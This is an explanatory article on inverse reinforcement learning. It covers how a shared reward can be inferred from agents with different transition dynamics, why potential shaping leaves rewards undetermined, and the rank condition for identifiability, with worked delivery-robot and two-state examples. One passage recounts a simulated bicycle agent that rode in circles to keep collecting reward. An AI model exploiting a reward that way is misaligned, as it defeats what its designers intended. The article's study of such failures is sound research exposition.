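# Learning a shared reward from agents with different dynamics and demonstrations

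## What does it mean for different agents to share a reward?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring a reward from behaviour, on the assumption that the behaviour pursues that reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward, which is a number for each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) trace the inverse problem, which is older than the name IRL, to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether optimal control decisions reveal the cost function behind them, and to economists of the 1970s who tried to infer utilities from observed choices.

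When several agents want the same thing in different circumstances, an action that works for one may fail for another, and each agent's demonstrations cover different situations. This matters for alignment because researchers hope to infer values from some agents, usually people, and use those values to guide others, such as machines with different bodies and options. A reward that perfectly explains what the people did can still lead the machine to pursue the wrong goal.

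### Two delivery robots at a ramp

Suppose a company runs delivery robots in several buildings. The robots all have the same job of bringing parcels to a loading dock at little cost, but their motors differ in strength and the buildings differ in layout. At one junction, a robot can take a short ramp or a long level corridor.

The state s is the robot's situation, here its position and whether it has stalled, and the action a is its choice. The transition dynamics P(s'|s,a) give the probability of each next state s' after the robot takes action a in state s. A strong robot that tries the ramp reaches the dock with probability 0.95, and a weak one with probability 0.5; a robot that fails stalls permanently. A building's layout is also part of the dynamics, because "forward" moves a robot ahead in one building and leaves it against a wall in another. Robots in different buildings can therefore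 share one set of states, such as the squares of a grid.

Both robots have the same reward r(s,a): −1 for trying the ramp, −3 for taking the corridor, +1 for each time step spent at the dock after a delivery, and 0 for each step spent stalled. The discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) gives a reward t steps ahead the weight γ^t, so later rewards count for less. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and the value function V(s) is the discounted total reward an agent can expect from state s onwards under its policy. With γ = 0.9, the dock has value 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 for a robot that stays there for ever, and a stalled robot has value 0.

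An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s'), summed over next states s'.

The ramp is worth −1 + 0.9 × 0.95 × 10 = 7.55 to the strong robot and 3.5 to the weak one. The corridor always leads to the dock and is worth 6 to both. So the strong robot should climb the ramp and the weak one should take the corridor, even though both receive the same reward for each outcome.

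A robot that always took its best action would reveal very little, only which action came out on top. Much of the theory therefore assumes an entropy-regularised expert, an agent that maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus is λ times the entropy of its policy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices. Cao and colleagues derive the policy that such an expert follows, known as a softmax:

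π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/λ), summed over all actions b.

Here Q and V also include future bonuses. The expert takes every action with some probability and chooses better actions more often. A large λ makes the probabilities more even, and as λ approaches zero, the expert gets closer to always choosing the best action. Adding the same number to the reward everywhere doesn't change these probabilities. If λ = 1 and the robots have no further choices at the dock or after a stall, the strong robot takes the ramp about 82% of the time and the weak one about 8%.

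These frequencies carry more information than a list of best actions. The strong robot's odds are 0.825 to 0.175, and their logarithm is 1.55, the gap between 7.55 and 6. An observer who sees enough visits to the junction can estimate the odds by counting, and from them the gap. But this is a gap in Q, which mixes the immediate reward with everything that follows, and Cao and colleagues regard separating the two as the fundamental difficulty of IRL. This mixing also allows potential shaping, a change to the reward that doesn't affect one agent's behaviour.

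### The problem in general form

All N agents have the same states, actions, discount factor and reward r. Agent i has its own dynamics P_i and its own set of demonstrations D_i, which are sequences of states and actions. The learner sees D_1, …, D_N, may or may not know the dynamics, and has to infer r. Millard and Baheri (2026) set up almost exactly this problem in *Can Optimal Transport Improve Federated Inverse Reinforcement Learning?* In federated IRL, agents learn rewards from private data and a server combines the rewards. One of their tests uses simulated pendulums that differ in torque limits, damping and gravity but share the objective of staying balanced.

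A useful way to see where the agents differ is the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state and action under given dynamics:

ρ_i^π(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The probabilities ρ_i^π(s,a) come from running policy π under the dynamics P_i. The policy's discounted return, J_i(π; r), is the sum of ρ_i^π(s,a) r(s,a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ. All agents have the same reward, and their dynamics affect the return only through ρ_i^π. A policy that always chooses the ramp puts the strong robot at the dock for 85.5% of its discounted time and the weak robot for 45%.

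Agents with the same dynamics can still differ in their demonstration distributions, meaning how often each state and action appears in their records. For example, two robots with identical motors leave different records if only one starts every shift on the ground floor. The dynamics also affect the record, since a robot that takes the ramp 8% of the time provides few examples of climbing.

It is a strong assumption that the agents share a reward. An observer who compares 82% with 8% could equally conclude that the weak robot dislikes ramps. An observer who knows the rest of the reward but wrongly assumes that the weak robot has a strong motor has to set the ramp's reward to −5.05 instead of −1 to explain the robot's behavior. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies the reverse arrangement, in which agents have different rewards in one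 environment. For example, when a train line closes, commuters choose new routes according to how much each of them minds cost, delay and crowding. The assumption of a shared reward can be justified for robots if we know that a single company set them all the same task, but for people or firms it has to be argued for.

### Imitation, prediction and recovery

If the goal is only to imitate each agent, a learner needs the policies π_i but no reward. Behaviour cloning, which fits a policy directly to the recorded actions, is enough when the records are plentiful and nothing changes. But a copied policy can perform poorly on a different robot. If the weak robot adopts the strong robot's 82% habit, its expected return at the junction falls from about 5.8 to about 3.9.

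Predicting what an agent will do in a changed environment is harder. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) formalizes one version of this task, in which the reward stays the same, the transition dynamics change, and the goal is to compute the new optimal policy. A company might want to know what the strong robot will do after its motor wears out. It can't rely on the robot's old policy, which was suited to the motor's original condition.

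Economists call this point the Lucas critique. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas objected to using statistical models of the economy to compare government policies. The equations in those models describe the decision rules of consumers and firms. Those rules are best responses to the conditions people expect, so when a new policy changes the conditions, the rules change too. Lucas granted that the models forecast well over short periods, but argued that this was no evidence that they could evaluate a policy.

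Lucas's example of an investment tax credit shows how large the error can be. Earlier estimates had treated the credit as permanent, but a firm that expects it to vanish next year has a reason to invest sooner that a permanent credit would not give it. With a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15% a year, Lucas calculated that switching on a frequent but short-lived credit would raise the desired capital stock about seven times as much as the permanent-credit formula implied. For a credit that is absent for five years on average and then lasts one, the ratio was about 4.5. The firms have the same goal throughout, which is to maximize expected after-tax profit. Only the process that governs the credit differs, and that process is part of the transition dynamics as described above.

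Tran and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated recommender system. They fitted several methods to the choices of simulated users, then made each user's favourite genre scarcer in the recommendations and compared the resulting policies with the true optimum. Behaviour cloning was competitive when the environment stayed the same, but it got worse as the new environment differed more from the original. Their own method, which infers rewards and uses them to plan again, kept the highest return across the changes they tried.

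So prediction requires more than the policy, but not always the whole reward. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, study the economists' counterpart of the entropy-regularised expert. Many different payoffs fit such an agent's choices, but for some changes all of those payoffs imply the same new behaviour. This holds when the change adds a known amount to the payoffs, or removes an action. In an application to American farmland, two versions of a model with different assumed costs of switching between land uses gave the same long-run response to crop returns. Their responses to a rise in the cost of replanting, which resembled a fertiliser tax, differed and could even go in opposite directions.

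Earlier work that Kalouptsidi and colleagues build on showed that an agent's old choices generally do not determine its behaviour after the transition dynamics change, unless the economist restricts the form of the payoffs. Such a restriction helps only if it is correct. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues likewise find that data of this kind determine only a narrow set of predictions exactly. Observing several agents with different dynamics helps. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which observing several experts is enough to train an optimal agent for a new environment, even though the exact reward remains unknown.

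The remaining aim, and the most ambitious, is to recover r itself, usually up to a constant. This makes sense when nobody can say in advance where the reward will be used. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes the purpose of IRL roughly this way, as recovering rewards that transfer between environments with different dynamics. A correct forecast of behaviour may also not be enough because, as Kalouptsidi and colleagues show, one can know exactly how agents will respond to a policy and still be unable to tell how much better or worse off it leaves them.

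### When a learned reward has the same meaning for everyone

Semantic consistency is the property that a learned reward ranks behaviour as the true reward does under every agent's own dynamics. Write r̂ for the learned reward. Then for every agent i and every pair of policies π and π′,

J_i(π; r̂) > J_i(π′; r̂) exactly when J_i(π; r) > J_i(π′; r).

The words "every agent" matter most in this definition. Suppose a learner gets everything about the delivery robots right except the value of the corridor, which it estimates as −6 instead of −3. The two routes are then worth the following to each robot.

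| | Ramp, true reward | Corridor, true reward | Ramp, learned reward | Corridor, learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong motor | 7.55 | 6 | 7.55 | 3 |
| Weak motor | 3.5 | 6 | 3.5 | 3 |

The learned reward ranks the routes correctly for the strong robot, so checking that robot's preferred route would reveal no error. But it reverses the correct ranking for the weak robot, and a planner using it would send that robot up a ramp where it stalls half the time.

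People also use such phrases more loosely, for example to mean that the learned reward has the same value as the true one in every state. Equal values guarantee semantic consistency but aren't necessary for it. Doubling the reward and adding 5 everywhere changes the values but preserves every agent's ranking (though an entropy-regularised expert would act more decisively unless λ also doubled). Nearly equal values, however, may not be enough. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) reports "shared reward consistency" as the correlation between the raw rewards that two methods learned from the same participants, about 0.75 on a pedestrian task and 0.86 on a highway task. This correlation is a reasonable check on whether two methods agree, but it doesn't determine how the rewards rank behaviour. In the robot example, the true and learned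 rewards correlate at 0.97 over the four numbers, and the weak robot still gets the wrong route.

Another loose sense is that a feature's weight has the right sign, for example that the reward rises with distance from the nearest obstacle. A wrong sign is certainly a bad symptom, but a reward can have the right sign and still be wrong, as the corridor cost above was. The size of the weight determines what the robot gives up to stay clear of obstacles, and if the weight is too large, the robot may avoid them and never deliver anything.

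Papers on federated IRL use the phrase without formally defining it. Millard and Baheri warn that a combined reward may fail to preserve "consistent behavioral semantics" across agents with distinct dynamics, and describe the result of their own method as semantically consistent. Their theorem bounds the numerical distance between the combined reward and the true one. In their grid-world example, they point to the combined reward's positive weight on distance from obstacles, whereas several of the separately learned rewards had made obstacles attractive. They also measure how often policies trained on the combined reward succeed in each agent's environment. This comes closer to the definition above, but it tests only the behaviour the reward ranks highest.

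## Why does one agent's behaviour leave its reward undetermined?

An observer who can watch a single entropy-regularised expert indefinitely can learn its policy π(a|s) and dynamics P(s'|s,a) by counting how often each action and transition occurs, provided, as Cao and colleagues note, that the agent can get from any state to any other. But even if the observer also knows the discount factor γ and the randomness parameter λ, infinitely many rewards fit the agent's behaviour perfectly, and some of them would lead a different agent to the wrong place.

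### All the rewards that fit

For an entropy-regularised expert, the value of a state is V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,b)/λ), summed over all actions b. The softmax policy can therefore be written as π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ), and taking logarithms gives

λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s).

So the action frequencies show how far each action falls short of V(s). Substituting the definition of Q(s,a) and rearranging gives

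r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s').

The observer knows everything on the right except V. Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues shows that the behaviour provides no information about V at all. For any function v of the state, the reward

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s')

produces exactly the policy π and has v as its value function.

To check this, add γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s') to both sides. The right-hand side becomes λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Then divide by λ, exponentiate and sum over the actions. Since the probabilities π(a|s) sum to 1, the right-hand side becomes exp(v(s)/λ), so v satisfies the equation that defines the value function.

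To show that no other function satisfies the equation, Cao and colleagues consider the state where the true value function exceeds v by the most. The excess there is at most γ times itself, and since γ is below 1, it can't be positive. The same argument at the state where v exceeds the true value function by the most shows that v is never larger either. The two functions are therefore equal, and the softmax formula gives back π.

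Counting the free numbers leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, a reward has nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one value v(s) per state. On a grid of 100 squares with four actions, the reward has 400 numbers, and knowing the policy perfectly fixes 300 of them. One of the remaining 100 is harmless, since adding a constant c to v adds (1 − γ)c to the reward everywhere. The other 99 can matter to an agent with different dynamics.

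Any two rewards that explain the same policy share the term λ log π(a|s), so they differ only by a potential-shaping term, v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s'), where v now stands for the difference between the two value functions. Because this term contains P, the set of reward changes that leave one agent's behaviour unchanged depends on that agent's dynamics.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits two economists, Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, with reaching essentially the same result earlier, in 2002. In their model, the agent always takes its best option, but random shocks that the observer can't see change the appeal of each option at each moment. With the usual distribution of shocks, this agent behaves exactly like the entropy-regularised expert. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result beyond finite sets of states and actions, and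 adds that the reward can also take any value in situations the expert has no chance of reaching.

More data from the same agent doesn't narrow down the reward. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out, shaping raises or lowers all the exponents in a state's softmax by the same amount, so rewards that differ only by shaping give the data the same likelihood. An algorithm that maximises likelihood needs another rule to choose among them.

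The simplest choice is v = 0, which gives r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s). An action's reward then depends only on how likely the agent is to take it in that state. This reward describes a myopic agent, which ignores where its actions lead. Cao and colleagues argue that many IRL methods tacitly assume such an agent.

### A reward that fits one agent and misdirects another

Suppose an environment has two states, 0 and 1, with γ = 0.9. The true reward is 1 for every step in state 1 and 0 for every step in state 0, whatever the action. For agent A, "stay" keeps it in its current state and "move" takes it to the other state. These actions have the opposite effects for agent B, so "stay" makes it switch states and "move" keeps it in place. A learner that knows A's dynamics exactly observes A and infers the reward r′, which is the true reward shaped with v(0) = 0 and v(1) = −10.

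| State and action | A goes to | B goes to | True reward | Learned reward r′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, stay | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, move | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 1, stay | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, move | 0 | 1 | 1 | −9 |

For example, r′(0,move) is 0 + 0 − 0.9 × (−10) = 9, because A's move from state 0 ends in state 1.

Without the randomness bonus, state 1 is worth 10 to A under the true reward, and state 0 is worth 9. In state 0, moving beats staying by 9 − 8.1 = 0.9, and in state 1, staying beats moving by 10 − 9.1 = 0.9. Under r′, state 1 is worth 0 and state 0 is worth 9, but both gaps are still 0.9. Including the bonus doesn't change the gaps, so with λ = 1, A takes the action that leads to state 1 about 71% of the time under either reward.

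If B is given r′, it can choose "move" in state 0, remain there and collect 9 at every step, for a total of 90. In state 1, its best choice is "stay", which takes it back to state 0. B therefore settles in state 0, where the true reward is zero. With λ = 1, it picks an action leading to state 1 about once in 27 million choices.

To see what went wrong, write A's shaping in terms of B's dynamics:

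r′(s,a) = [r(s,a) + v(s) − γ Σ P_B(s'|s,a) v(s')] + γ Σ (P_B(s'|s,a) − P_A(s'|s,a)) v(s').

The part in square brackets is the true reward shaped under B's own dynamics, so it alone would leave B's behaviour unchanged. The last term does affect B's behaviour in this example, because it adds 9 to each action that takes B to state 0 and subtracts 9 from each action that takes B to state 1, which outweighs the one unit per step that state 1 is worth under the true reward.

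Other choices of v are less harmful, and some are harmless. In this example, B heads for state 1 only if v(0) − v(1) is less than 0.5. A's record, however long, contains no information about that difference. The myopic reward λ log π(a|s) corresponds to a difference of 1, so it also fails. It makes B choose the same labels as A in the same proportions, which takes B to state 0 about 71% of the time.

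Economists usually remove the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in every state, typically at zero. In a well-known model of bus maintenance by John Rust, Kang explains, the anchor is replacing the engine, whose cost the economist specifies in advance. If action a* has zero reward in state s, the formula for r becomes

V(s) = −λ log π(a*|s) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a*) V(s').

This is one equation per state for one unknown per state. It has a unique solution, from which the whole reward follows. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction, because it doesn't limit the preferences that the model can represent. That is reasonable if the reward will only ever describe A. But suppose an economist fixes "stay" at zero in both states of the example. The unique reward that fits A is then r′, the one that misdirects B. An anchor makes a reward safe to transfer only if the anchored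 numbers are actually true. (A rule that the reward may depend only on the state would have excluded r′, but such a rule can also be false.)

Villin and colleagues say more generally that demonstrations in one environment leave open a subspace of rewards specific to that environment, and that a learned reward transfers only to dynamics whose subspace overlaps enough with that one. Observing B as well would rule out r′, since B actually heads for state 1. A rank condition on the two agents' dynamics determines when a second agent is enough.

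### Why the classic shaping theorem is still right

A theorem seems to contradict this example. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that potential shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics. They wanted to help agents learn faster by giving them hints, which can easily go wrong. Klassen's slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a simulated bicycle from 1998 whose designers rewarded it for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius, collecting the reward on each lap.

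Ng, Harada and Russell's remedy was to choose a potential Φ(s) for every state and add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) whenever the agent goes from s to s'. (Their Φ is −v in the notation used here.) A bicycle that rides in a circle then loses on the way back what it gained on the way out. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give the short argument for why this is safe. The discounted total of the added terms along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … is

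(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Every term cancels except −Φ(s₀), if Φ is bounded. The agent can't change where it starts, so the hint adds the same amount to every policy's return. The terms cancel on every path, whichever one the dynamics lead the agent to take. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) extends the theorem to entropy-regularised agents.

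The two results fit together because Ng, Harada and Russell's bonus depends on the state that the agent actually reaches. In the two-state example, their version, with the true reward included, gives 9 for going from state 0 to state 1, −9 for going back, and 0 for remaining in either state. B chooses "stay" in state 0, receives 9 for reaching state 1, and then remains there, as it should. The learned reward r′(s,a) instead gives 9 for choosing "move" in state 0, because that is how A gets to state 1, so A's expected next state is built into the reward. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) makes the same point for deterministic dynamics. Once an action leads to a different state, a reward on states and actions that was shaped under the old dynamics is no longer a harmless reshaping of the true one.

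A's data can't show whether the reward is for choosing "move" in state 0 or for arriving in state 1, because every time A made that choice, it arrived in state 1.

Random dynamics don't determine the reward either. Although the same action can then lead to different next states, the agent has to choose before it knows the outcome, so only the average reward affects its choice. The strong delivery robot stalls on 5% of its attempts at the ramp. A penalty of 1 for every attempt and a penalty of 20 for every stall both average 1 per attempt, so the robot would choose the ramp 82% of the time under either. For the weak robot, which stalls half the time, the stall penalty averages 10 per attempt. Letting the learned reward depend on the next state therefore makes shaping safe but introduces another ambiguity. Wherever B's transition probabilities differ from A's, one can choose next-state rewards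 that have the right average for A and any average at all for B.

Adamczyk and colleagues restate Cao and colleagues' formula with v(s') for the actual next state in place of its expectation. This makes no difference to the behaviour of a single agent with fixed dynamics, but it makes a large difference to a second agent's. In the restated form, the terms in v cancel for every agent by the 1999 theorem, leaving λ log π(a|s), a reward for copying A's choices. B would then go to the wrong state most of the time, even if the learner had found A's true value function. With the expectation under A's dynamics and the true value function, the formula returns the true reward, which is right for B too.

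The cancellation also depends on the task having no end. If the task stops after T steps, Jenner and colleagues' sum leaves a term γ^T Φ(s_T), which the agent can affect through its choices. A deadline can therefore help the observer identify the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that one agent's behaviour can determine the reward up to a constant if the reward doesn't change over time, the observer knows the terminal reward (given for the state where the task ends), and the agent's possible action sequences lead to sufficiently varied paths. In the two-state example, suppose A has one step left, is in state 0, and receives no terminal reward. Under the true reward it is indifferent between its actions, but under r′ it strongly prefers "move", which yields 9 more. The observer needs many repetitions of the task to learn how A behaves at each distance from the deadline. If the reward may change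 from step to step, A's behaviour leaves it as undetermined as in the endless task.

### What a deterministic expert hides

An expert that always takes its best action never shows how much worse the other actions are.

For these experts the literature works with the feasible set, which contains all the rewards that are consistent with the observed behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) gives the standard definition: a reward is feasible if the expert's policy is optimal for it, meaning that no action in any state is better than what the expert does. This condition consists of inequalities. In the notation used here, the feasible rewards are

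r(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s') − c(s,a),

where c(s,a) is zero for the action that the expert takes and can be any non-negative number for the others. For the entropy-regularised expert, −λ log π(a|s) takes the place of c(s,a), and the observer can measure it. Here the observer knows only that it isn't negative. The n values of v and the n(k − 1) unknown shortfalls add up to nk, as many free numbers as the reward had to begin with. The behaviour rules out some regions of possible rewards but doesn't fix a single number.

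Without any randomness, agent A goes to state 1 and stays there. If all other rewards keep their true values, the reward for choosing "stay" in state 0 could be any number below 0.9, such as 0.8 or −1,000, and A would behave identically. But "stay" takes B from state 0 to state 1, so with a reward of −1,000 for that action, B would never leave state 0. No shaping is involved this time, since A's value function is the same in every case.

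The feasible set also contains useless rewards. Cao and colleagues mention a constant reward, which makes every action optimal and so "explains" any behaviour. Multiplying a reward by a positive number changes nothing either, so the scale is open as well. (The entropy-regularised expert does reveal the scale to an observer who knows λ.)

Learners deal with this by adding a rule for choosing one reward from the set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) warns that a standard solver may return a constant reward, depending on how it breaks ties. The paper proposes penalising rewards that make unobserved actions look optimal, then choosing the reward that most separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be much worse. These rules are sensible ways to avoid a useless answer, but they assume things about the reward that the demonstrations don't support,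 and they don't favour the number that B needs.

This problem also arises when an expert is only nearly deterministic, because the more reliably an agent pursues its reward, the less an observer can learn about the options it turns down. In the two-state example with λ = 1, A takes the worse action 29% of the time, and an observer can measure the gap of 0.9 quickly. With λ = 0.1, A takes it about once in 8,100 choices, and with λ = 0.05, about once in 66 million.

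## When do several agents with different dynamics determine the reward?

Even an entropy-regularised expert's policy leaves n numbers in the reward undetermined, one for each state. Observing a second agent with the same reward but different dynamics can determine the reward up to a constant. Whether it does depends only on the two agents' dynamics and discount factors, so an observer who knows these can check before seeing any demonstrations.

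### The freedom that two agents share

Suppose two different rewards both explain everything that agents A and B do. Since both rewards fit A, they differ by a shaping term under A's dynamics. Since both also fit B, the same difference must be a shaping term under B's dynamics. So there are functions v_A and v_B of the state such that, for every state and action,

v_A(s) − γ_A Σ P_A(s'|s,a) v_A(s') = v_B(s) − γ_B Σ P_B(s'|s,a) v_B(s').

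The two agents together rule out every reward change except those that satisfy this equation. Constant v_A and v_B can always satisfy it. If v_A equals c everywhere, the left side is (1 − γ_A)c, and setting v_B = c(1 − γ_A)/(1 − γ_B) makes the right side equal to it. This change adds the same number to the reward everywhere, and no set of agents can rule it out.

Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments "value-distinguishing" if the equation holds only when at least one of the two functions is constant. They prove that the two agents' behaviour in such a pair determines their common reward up to a constant, if one exists. The definition is hard to check because it covers every possible pair of functions, and they did not check it in their own experiments. Rolland and colleagues found an equivalent condition that a computer can check directly.

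### The rank condition

The earlier formula for the reward, r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s'), holds for each agent with its own policy, values, discount factor and dynamics. Setting the two versions equal removes the unknown reward. With the policies moved to one side, this gives

V_A(s) − γ_A Σ P_A(s'|s,a) V_A(s') − V_B(s) + γ_B Σ P_B(s'|s,a) V_B(s') = λ log π_B(a|s) − λ log π_A(a|s).

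The observer knows the right-hand side from the two agents' action frequencies. The left-hand side is linear in the 2n unknown values in V_A and V_B. There are nk equations, one for each state and action. Let P_A^a and P_B^a be the n-by-n tables of A's and B's transition probabilities under action a, and let I be the identity matrix. The coefficients for action a are the blocks I − γ_A P_A^a and −(I − γ_B P_B^a) side by side, and stacking these rows for all k actions gives the full matrix.

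The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row is a linear combination of the others, so here it counts the independent equations. It is always less than 2n because the constant shift solves the equations when their right-hand sides are set to zero. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1, which they write as 2|S| − 1.

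If the rank is 2n − 1, the equations determine V_A up to a constant shift, and substituting V_A into A's version of the formula gives the reward up to a constant. If the rank is lower, the equations also allow other changes to V_A, which change the reward by more than a constant. For N agents, the required rank is Nn − 1.

In the two-state example, A's "stay" has the same effect as B's "move", and A's "move" has the same effect as B's "stay". With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9 for both agents, the equations are as follows.

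| State and action | V_A(0) | V_A(1) | V_B(0) | V_B(1) | Right-hand side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, stay | 0.1 | 0 | −1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0, move | 1 | −0.9 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.9 |
| 1, stay | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −1 | −0.9 |
| 1, move | −0.9 | 1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

The right-hand sides are 0.9 or −0.9 because about 71% of the time each agent takes the action that leads to state 1, and the logarithm of 0.71/0.29 is 0.9. We write g_A for V_A(1) − V_A(0) and g_B for the same gap in B's values. Subtracting the "1, stay" row from the "0, stay" row gives 1.9 g_B − 0.1 g_A = 1.8. Subtracting the "0, move" row from the "1, move" row gives 1.9 g_A − 0.1 g_B = 1.8. The only solution is g_A = g_B = 1, so the rank is 3, as two states require. Substituting this gap into the formula for r gives a reward that is 1 higher in state 1 than in state 0 whatever the action, which is the true reward up to a constant.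 The misleading reward r′ would need g_A = −9, and no value of g_B then satisfies both equations.

The equations also test whether the agents share a reward. The two "stay" rows add up to the same coefficients as the two "move" rows, so if a single reward explains both agents, the right-hand sides must also have equal sums. Here both sums are zero. Larger problems provide many more checks. With 100 states and four actions, at most 199 of the 400 equations are independent, so at least 201 serve as checks.

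### When a second agent differs too little

Observing both delivery robots doesn't satisfy the condition, even though they have different motors, because their dynamics differ only on the ramp. With three states (at the junction, at the dock, stalled), the matrix needs rank 5 but has rank 4. Besides the constant, the observer can still add any number to the rewards of both routes, as long as it is the same for each. Each robot passes the junction only once, so this addition never affects its choice of route.

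Two agents with the same discount factor can determine the reward up to a constant only if their dynamics differ in at least n − 1 combinations of state and action, where n is the number of states. Suppose the dynamics differ in m combinations, and take any function v of the state whose expected next value is the same for both agents in those m cases. Its shaping term is then the same for both agents, so their behaviour can't rule it out. Requiring equal expected values puts m linear conditions on the n values of v, which leaves at least n − m of them free. Only one can be free if the reward is determined up to a constant, so m must be at least n − 1. On a grid of 100 squares with four actions, the dynamics must differ in at least 99 of the 400 combinations.

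A change that affects every movement easily passes this count. In one test, Rolland and colleagues compared two agents on a 100-square grid, one with α = 0.4 and the other with α = 0.2, both with γ = 0.9. Each agent moves as intended with probability 1 − α and otherwise moves to a random neighbouring square. The reward depended on the square and included penalties of 30 for moving right, 20 for moving down and 10 for moving left. The rank condition held, and the method recovered the whole reward up to a constant. They also drew transition probabilities and rewards at random for 18 states and five actions, and the matrix had the required rank of 35 in all 100 draws.

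These tests used the exact policies and dynamics, so they confirm the algebra but don't show how well the method works on real records. Even a tiny error in the estimated dynamics can change a matrix's rank, so Rolland and colleagues give a safer test based on the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it responds to changes in different directions. If each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one in spectral norm (the most by which the error matrix can stretch a unit vector), the condition holds for the true dynamics whenever the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix exceeds ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor. In the two-state example, that singular value is 0.2 for the exact matrix, so estimates that give about the same value pass if ε is below about 0.11. Passing the test shows that the true dynamics would determine the reward, but not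 how precisely a limited set of demonstrations determines it, which depends on the principal angles between the agents' shaping freedoms.

Rolland and colleagues show that the same rank condition applies if the expert maximises reward with any other strongly convex penalty on its policy in place of the entropy bonus, because the penalty changes only the known right-hand side. The condition doesn't apply to a deterministic expert, or to one that is deterministic except for occasional uniformly random choices, which carry no information about how good the actions are.

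The "two agents" can also be the same agent before and after its environment changes, if its reward stays fixed and it adapts to the change. A firm before and after a reform is an example.

### What no number of agents can reveal

Some rewards remain undetermined no matter how many agents the observer sees. For example, the delivery robots might work outdoors, with a state that includes whether it is raining. The weather depends only on the previous weather, so economists would call it an exogenous variable. Adding 5 to the reward of every action taken in the rain doesn't change how any robot behaves, because no robot can affect the weather, so every policy gets the same expected total from this bonus.

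In terms of shaping, let g(e) be the bonus in weather e, and let W_i(e'|e) be the probability that weather e' follows weather e where robot i works. The bonus is a shaping term for robot i if some function v_i of the weather satisfies

v_i(e) − γ_i Σ W_i(e'|e) v_i(e') = g(e).

This gives one equation and one unknown for each kind of weather, and it always has a solution because γ_i is below 1, even if one robot works in a wet city and another in a dry one. Rolland and colleagues prove the general result that if any part of the state evolves this way, the reward can't be identified even up to a constant, however many experts there are. An exogenous variable with m possible values leaves at least m free numbers, one of which is the usual constant.

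Such variables are common. The paper's examples are customer demand in inventory control, weather in wildfire management, and stock market movements. But the freedom they create is limited, because a bonus for rain doesn't change any comparison between actions in the same weather. An observer may still learn that rain makes the ramp less attractive relative to the corridor.

A reward bonus on a variable that the demonstrators can't influence is harmless if the agent that will use the reward can't influence it either, but dangerous if it can. Small investors take market prices as given, so their trades don't show whether they would prefer a higher or a lower market for its own sake. A reward could fit all the small investors' trades perfectly and still lead a fund large enough to move prices to push the market in the direction they dislike.

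### When the remaining ambiguity is harmless

A learner often doesn't need to identify the reward fully. Suppose it finds a reward that fits A and B and uses it to train an agent C with other dynamics. Rolland and colleagues say that A and B "generalize" to C if every reward that fits A and B gives C an optimal policy. This happens exactly when every shaping term that A and B share is also a shaping term for C.

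They express this, too, as a condition on ranks. Adding C to the equations adds C's n values as unknowns. A and B generalise to C if and only if the rank of the three-agent matrix is exactly n higher than that of the two-agent matrix. In that case, C's demonstrations would determine C's values but wouldn't rule out any reward that fits A and B. If the rank rises by more than n, some reward fits A and B perfectly but gives C a suboptimal policy.

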